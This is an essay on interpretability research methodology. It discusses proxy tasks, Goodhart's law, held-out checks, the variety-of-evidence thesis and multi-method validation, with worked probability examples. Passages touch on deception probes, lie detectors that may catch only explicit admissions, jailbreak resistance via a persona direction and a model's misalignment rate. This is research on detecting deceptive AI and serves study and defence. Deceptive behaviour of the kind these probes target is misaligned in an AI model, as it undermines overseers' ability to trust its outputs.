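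In another project that Lindsey supervised, a team led by Christina Lu spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" without a definite goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the assistant's persona. That suggested the task of holding the activations high along this direction and testing whether the model resisted jailbreaks better without losing any abilities. Google DeepMind thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the team had started from a task.

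A proxy score is better evidence if nobody has used it to make decisions during the work. But a team that waits until the end to use a proxy gets no warning that it is wasting its time. DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and partly to early access to new frontier models, where there is a lot left to find. It expects most of its readers to have neither advantage. A compromise would be to use one proxy during the work and keep another for the end.

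### Noticing that a proxy no longer tracks

DeepMind's remedy for Goodhart's law is to ask regularly how the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to adjust or replace the proxy when it does. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pragmatic approach but calls this advice more of a practice norm than a solution, because it doesn't tell a team how to notice, before spending months on the wrong thing, that its proxy has diverged from the real goal.

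*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that the hard part of using a deception probe is validating it. Anyone can train one on a few examples without understanding the model, but to find out whether it detects deception that doesn't show in the text, they need either a better understanding of the model's internals or better behavioural tests. On this view, using the probe only postpones the work of understanding the model. The post doesn't raise this objection to jailbreak probes, which people can check by reading the text.

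Another objection from 2026 is that scoring interventions displaces the effort to understand models. Work on a model's internals takes more effort than prompting but has to beat the same baselines, so only projects that improve a metric continue. Someone who learns how a model represents a concept, but can't use that knowledge to beat a prompt, has nothing to report. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thinks the same thing happened in AI research as a whole, which set aside the study of cognition when deep learning offered metrics that were easier to read. He admits that such a story is easy to construct in hindsight.

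DeepMind's framework allows for this in principle, because it accepts a correct prediction as a proxy task and doesn't require an insight about a model to beat rival techniques. The objection still has some force in practice, because a benchmark score is easier to compare across projects than an insight, and a busy manager may well rely on the score. A team could reduce the danger by reporting, for every project, both what changed in the model's behaviour and which explanations of the change it has ruled out. For Sonnet 4.5, the misalignment rate would be a strong behavioural result, but the report would also show that what was in the vector is still an open question.

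One way to notice that a proxy has stopped tracking its target is to hold back a second proxy and use it rarely. Suppose a team has tried 20 designs, so that its winner has a 64 per cent chance of detecting only admissions. The team then tests the winner on a small set of strategic lies. A general detector passes this test 80 per cent of the time, and an admission detector 10 per cent. If the winner passes, the chance that it detects only admissions falls to 18 per cent. A random sample held back from the original benchmark would show only whether the detector had memorised particular examples, because it would also consist of explicit admissions.

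A held-out proxy also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose one design in a thousand can exploit both the benchmark and the held-out proxy. A team that tries 20 designs has a 2 per cent chance of including one, but a team that tries 2,000 over several years has an 86 per cent chance. The team should therefore record how often it uses the held-out proxy, and replace it before it becomes another benchmark. It should also record both scores for each version. If the benchmark score has risen for three versions while the held-out score has stayed flat, the benchmark has probably stopped being useful.

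Changing the inputs can expose a flaw without a new task. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. If every doctor in their data is a man, the neuron could respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Telling which it is requires sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case from 2024, in which a refusal feature that researchers had identified using text in a chat format failed to generalise to ordinary web text. The original claim may still be right, but only for chats.

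A team can also try to pass its own test without the mechanism that the test is meant to detect. Lee and colleagues recall a similar result from popular datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where models could often predict the answer from only one of the two sentences. A model could therefore do well without comparing the sentences. For the lie detector, a sceptic could run a simple search for words such as "lie" and "pretend" on the benchmark. If the search scores 93 per cent and the detector scores 95, nearly all of the detector's score could come from those words.

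It is better if the person who tries this didn't invent the detector and gets credit for succeeding. A failed attempt to cheat is only as informative as the effort that went into it. None of these checks fully answers Amer's objection when the North Star concerns future models, because nobody can hold back a sample of those. But they can show, well before deployment, that a proxy has stopped tracking a more realistic one.

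### Two successes

Google DeepMind used to think that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. It now thinks that every method is flawed, and that rigour comes more from trying to falsify hypotheses and carefully combining evidence from several sources. A second source adds less if it could be wrong for the same reason as the first.

In the worked example with an even chance that a proxy tracks its target, one success doubles the odds of the hypothesis. Suppose the researcher gets a success on two such proxies. If their flaws are separate, each doubles the odds, and the likelihood ratio is

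$$\left(\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.80}{0.40}\right)^2 = 4$$

If both proxies share one flaw, either both track or neither does. The ratio is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.7^2}{0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.7^2} = \frac{0.65}{0.25} = 2.6$$

This second calculation still assumes that a flawed proxy has an independent 70 per cent chance of success on each task, but most flaws in interpretability are more consistent across tasks. If both of the shop's message sets are full of capitals, a direction for shouting will succeed on both. Suppose a shared flaw has a 70 per cent chance of producing two successes and otherwise produces two failures. The ratio then drops to 2.1, so the second success adds almost no evidence.

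| Chance that a proxy tracks | One success | Two successes, one shared flaw that always acts the same way | Two successes, one shared flaw that acts at random | Two successes, separate flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 | 13 | 30 |

The difference between separate and shared flaws is larger in absolute terms when the proxies are trustworthy. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.3 and each proxy has a 90 per cent chance of tracking. Two successes raise the hypothesis's probability to 0.93 if the proxies' flaws are separate, and to 0.81 if they share a flaw that always acts the same way.

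### The debate on varied evidence

These figures suggest that varied evidence generally supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, and it has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann compared two positive reports from one instrument with one report from each of two independent instruments. Let r be the chance that an instrument is reliable and a the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report at random. When both reports concern the same consequence of the hypothesis, two instruments are better only if

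$$1 - 2(1-a)(1-r) > 0$$

This fails when instruments are usually unreliable and unreliable ones seldom give positive reports. Two positive reports from a single instrument are then good evidence that it is reliable, which can outweigh the benefit of using independent instruments. The worked example shows the same reversal. If a proxy has only a 20 per cent chance of tracking, and succeeds 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't track, two successes have a likelihood ratio of 17 when the proxies share their flaw and only 6.8 when the flaws are separate.

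The reversal depends on assuming that an unreliable instrument gives random reports. Claveau instead assumed a systematic bias, under which a broken instrument that has given one positive report will give another. Repetition then can't show that the instrument is sound. In the worked example, this assumption lowers the ratio for a shared flaw from 17 to 3.0, and separate flaws are once more the better case. Claveau's assumption usually fits interpretability better, since most flaws there are consistent.

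Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, keep the assumption of systematic bias and distinguish two ways evidence can be varied. Its sources may be unreliable for different reasons, or it may concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In the extreme structures they compare, varying the reasons for unreliability always helps, but varying the consequences tested sometimes hurts, in some of their models even when the sources are probably reliable.

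Suppose the shop's researcher makes two predictions, each with a 30 per cent chance of coming true if her hypothesis is right and a 5 per cent chance if it is wrong. She grades both with one script, which has an even chance of being sound. If it isn't sound, it has a 70 per cent chance of passing everything. When the script reports that her first prediction came true, the probability of her hypothesis rises from 0.30 to 0.36. When it reports that the second came true as well, the probability falls to 0.33, because two such unlikely successes are better evidence that the script passes everything than that her hypothesis is right. She should check the script by hand before making any more predictions.

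Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best "an exception-prone rule of thumb". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* is a little more encouraging. It uses a more realistic model, in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones are not perfectly consistent, and the thesis fails in a considerably smaller range of cases. For someone choosing a second proxy, the practical advice is to change the most likely source of error first, and only then to consider testing a different prediction.

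### Separating the method from the trait

Researchers often can't tell by inspection whether two proxies share a flaw. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske faced this problem with personality tests, where two questionnaires may agree because people answer all of them in a similar way. In 1959 they proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods.

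The shop's researcher could use it for anger and urgency. She measures both in 200 messages, first with probes and then by asking the model to rate each message out of ten. The table gives two invented sets of correlations.

| Pair of measurements | Results that reflect the trait | Results that reflect the method |
|---|---|---|
| Anger by probe and anger by rating | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Anger by probe and urgency by probe | 0.3 | 0.7 |
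| Anger by probe and urgency by rating | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Campbell and Fiske wanted different methods of measuring the same trait to agree (convergent validity) and measures of different traits to disagree (discriminant validity). In the right-hand column, the anger probe correlates more strongly with the urgency probe than with the other measure of anger. Both probes may be responding to something like message length. A researcher who studied only anger would see a correlation of 0.3 between her two methods and might take it for modest confirmation.

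The matrix works only if the traits can vary separately and the methods really differ. Angry customers are often in a hurry, so she needs some messages that are angry but not urgent and some that are urgent but not angry. If she trained the probes on labels from the same model that produced the ratings, the two methods would not be independent, and their agreement would prove little.

### Several tests of one claim

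The work on backtracking, which Google DeepMind recounts in simplified form, combines several kinds of test. The claim is that a base model can already backtrack and that training it to reason mainly teaches it when to do so. The table lists the three tests the researchers ran, the control with random timing, and a further test that would strengthen the case.

| Test | Result | What the test assumes |
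|---|---|---|
| A. Compare the two models' predictions throughout text by the reasoning model | They differ mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait" | The reasoning model's text is a fair place to compare them |
| B. Let the base model continue that text from "Wait" | It backtracks reasonably well | The same as A, and also that the base model isn't just following the style of the text |
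| C. Let the base model write, and steer it to backtrack when the reasoning model says so | The hybrid recovers a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance | The vector triggers an ability instead of adding one, and the reasoning model supplies only the timing |
| D. Repeat C with random timing | The claim predicts a much smaller recovery | The random version backtracks as often as in C |
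| E. Repeat C, but insert the word "Wait" instead of steering | The claim predicts a similar recovery | The reasoning model supplies only the timing, as in C |

Tests A and B could both succeed simply because the reasoning model sets out its steps so clearly that any competent model could find the mistake in them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. Test C avoids this problem because the base model writes its own text, so C adds more to A than B does. But C introduces the steering vector, which might improve the base model's reasoning whenever it is applied. Test D would detect that effect, and Test E would not use the vector.

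C and E both assume that the reasoning model contributes only timing, and D doesn't remove that assumption. The reasoning model may be better at maths than the base model and may trigger backtracking whenever it detects that an answer is going wrong. The hybrid would then be getting information about the answer as well as timing, and random timing would do worse under either explanation. To separate these explanations, the researchers could take the timing from a third model that solves the problems equally well but has had no training in long reasoning. If that hybrid recovered just as much, the gain would probably come from detecting wrong answers, which a model can learn to do without being trained in when to backtrack.
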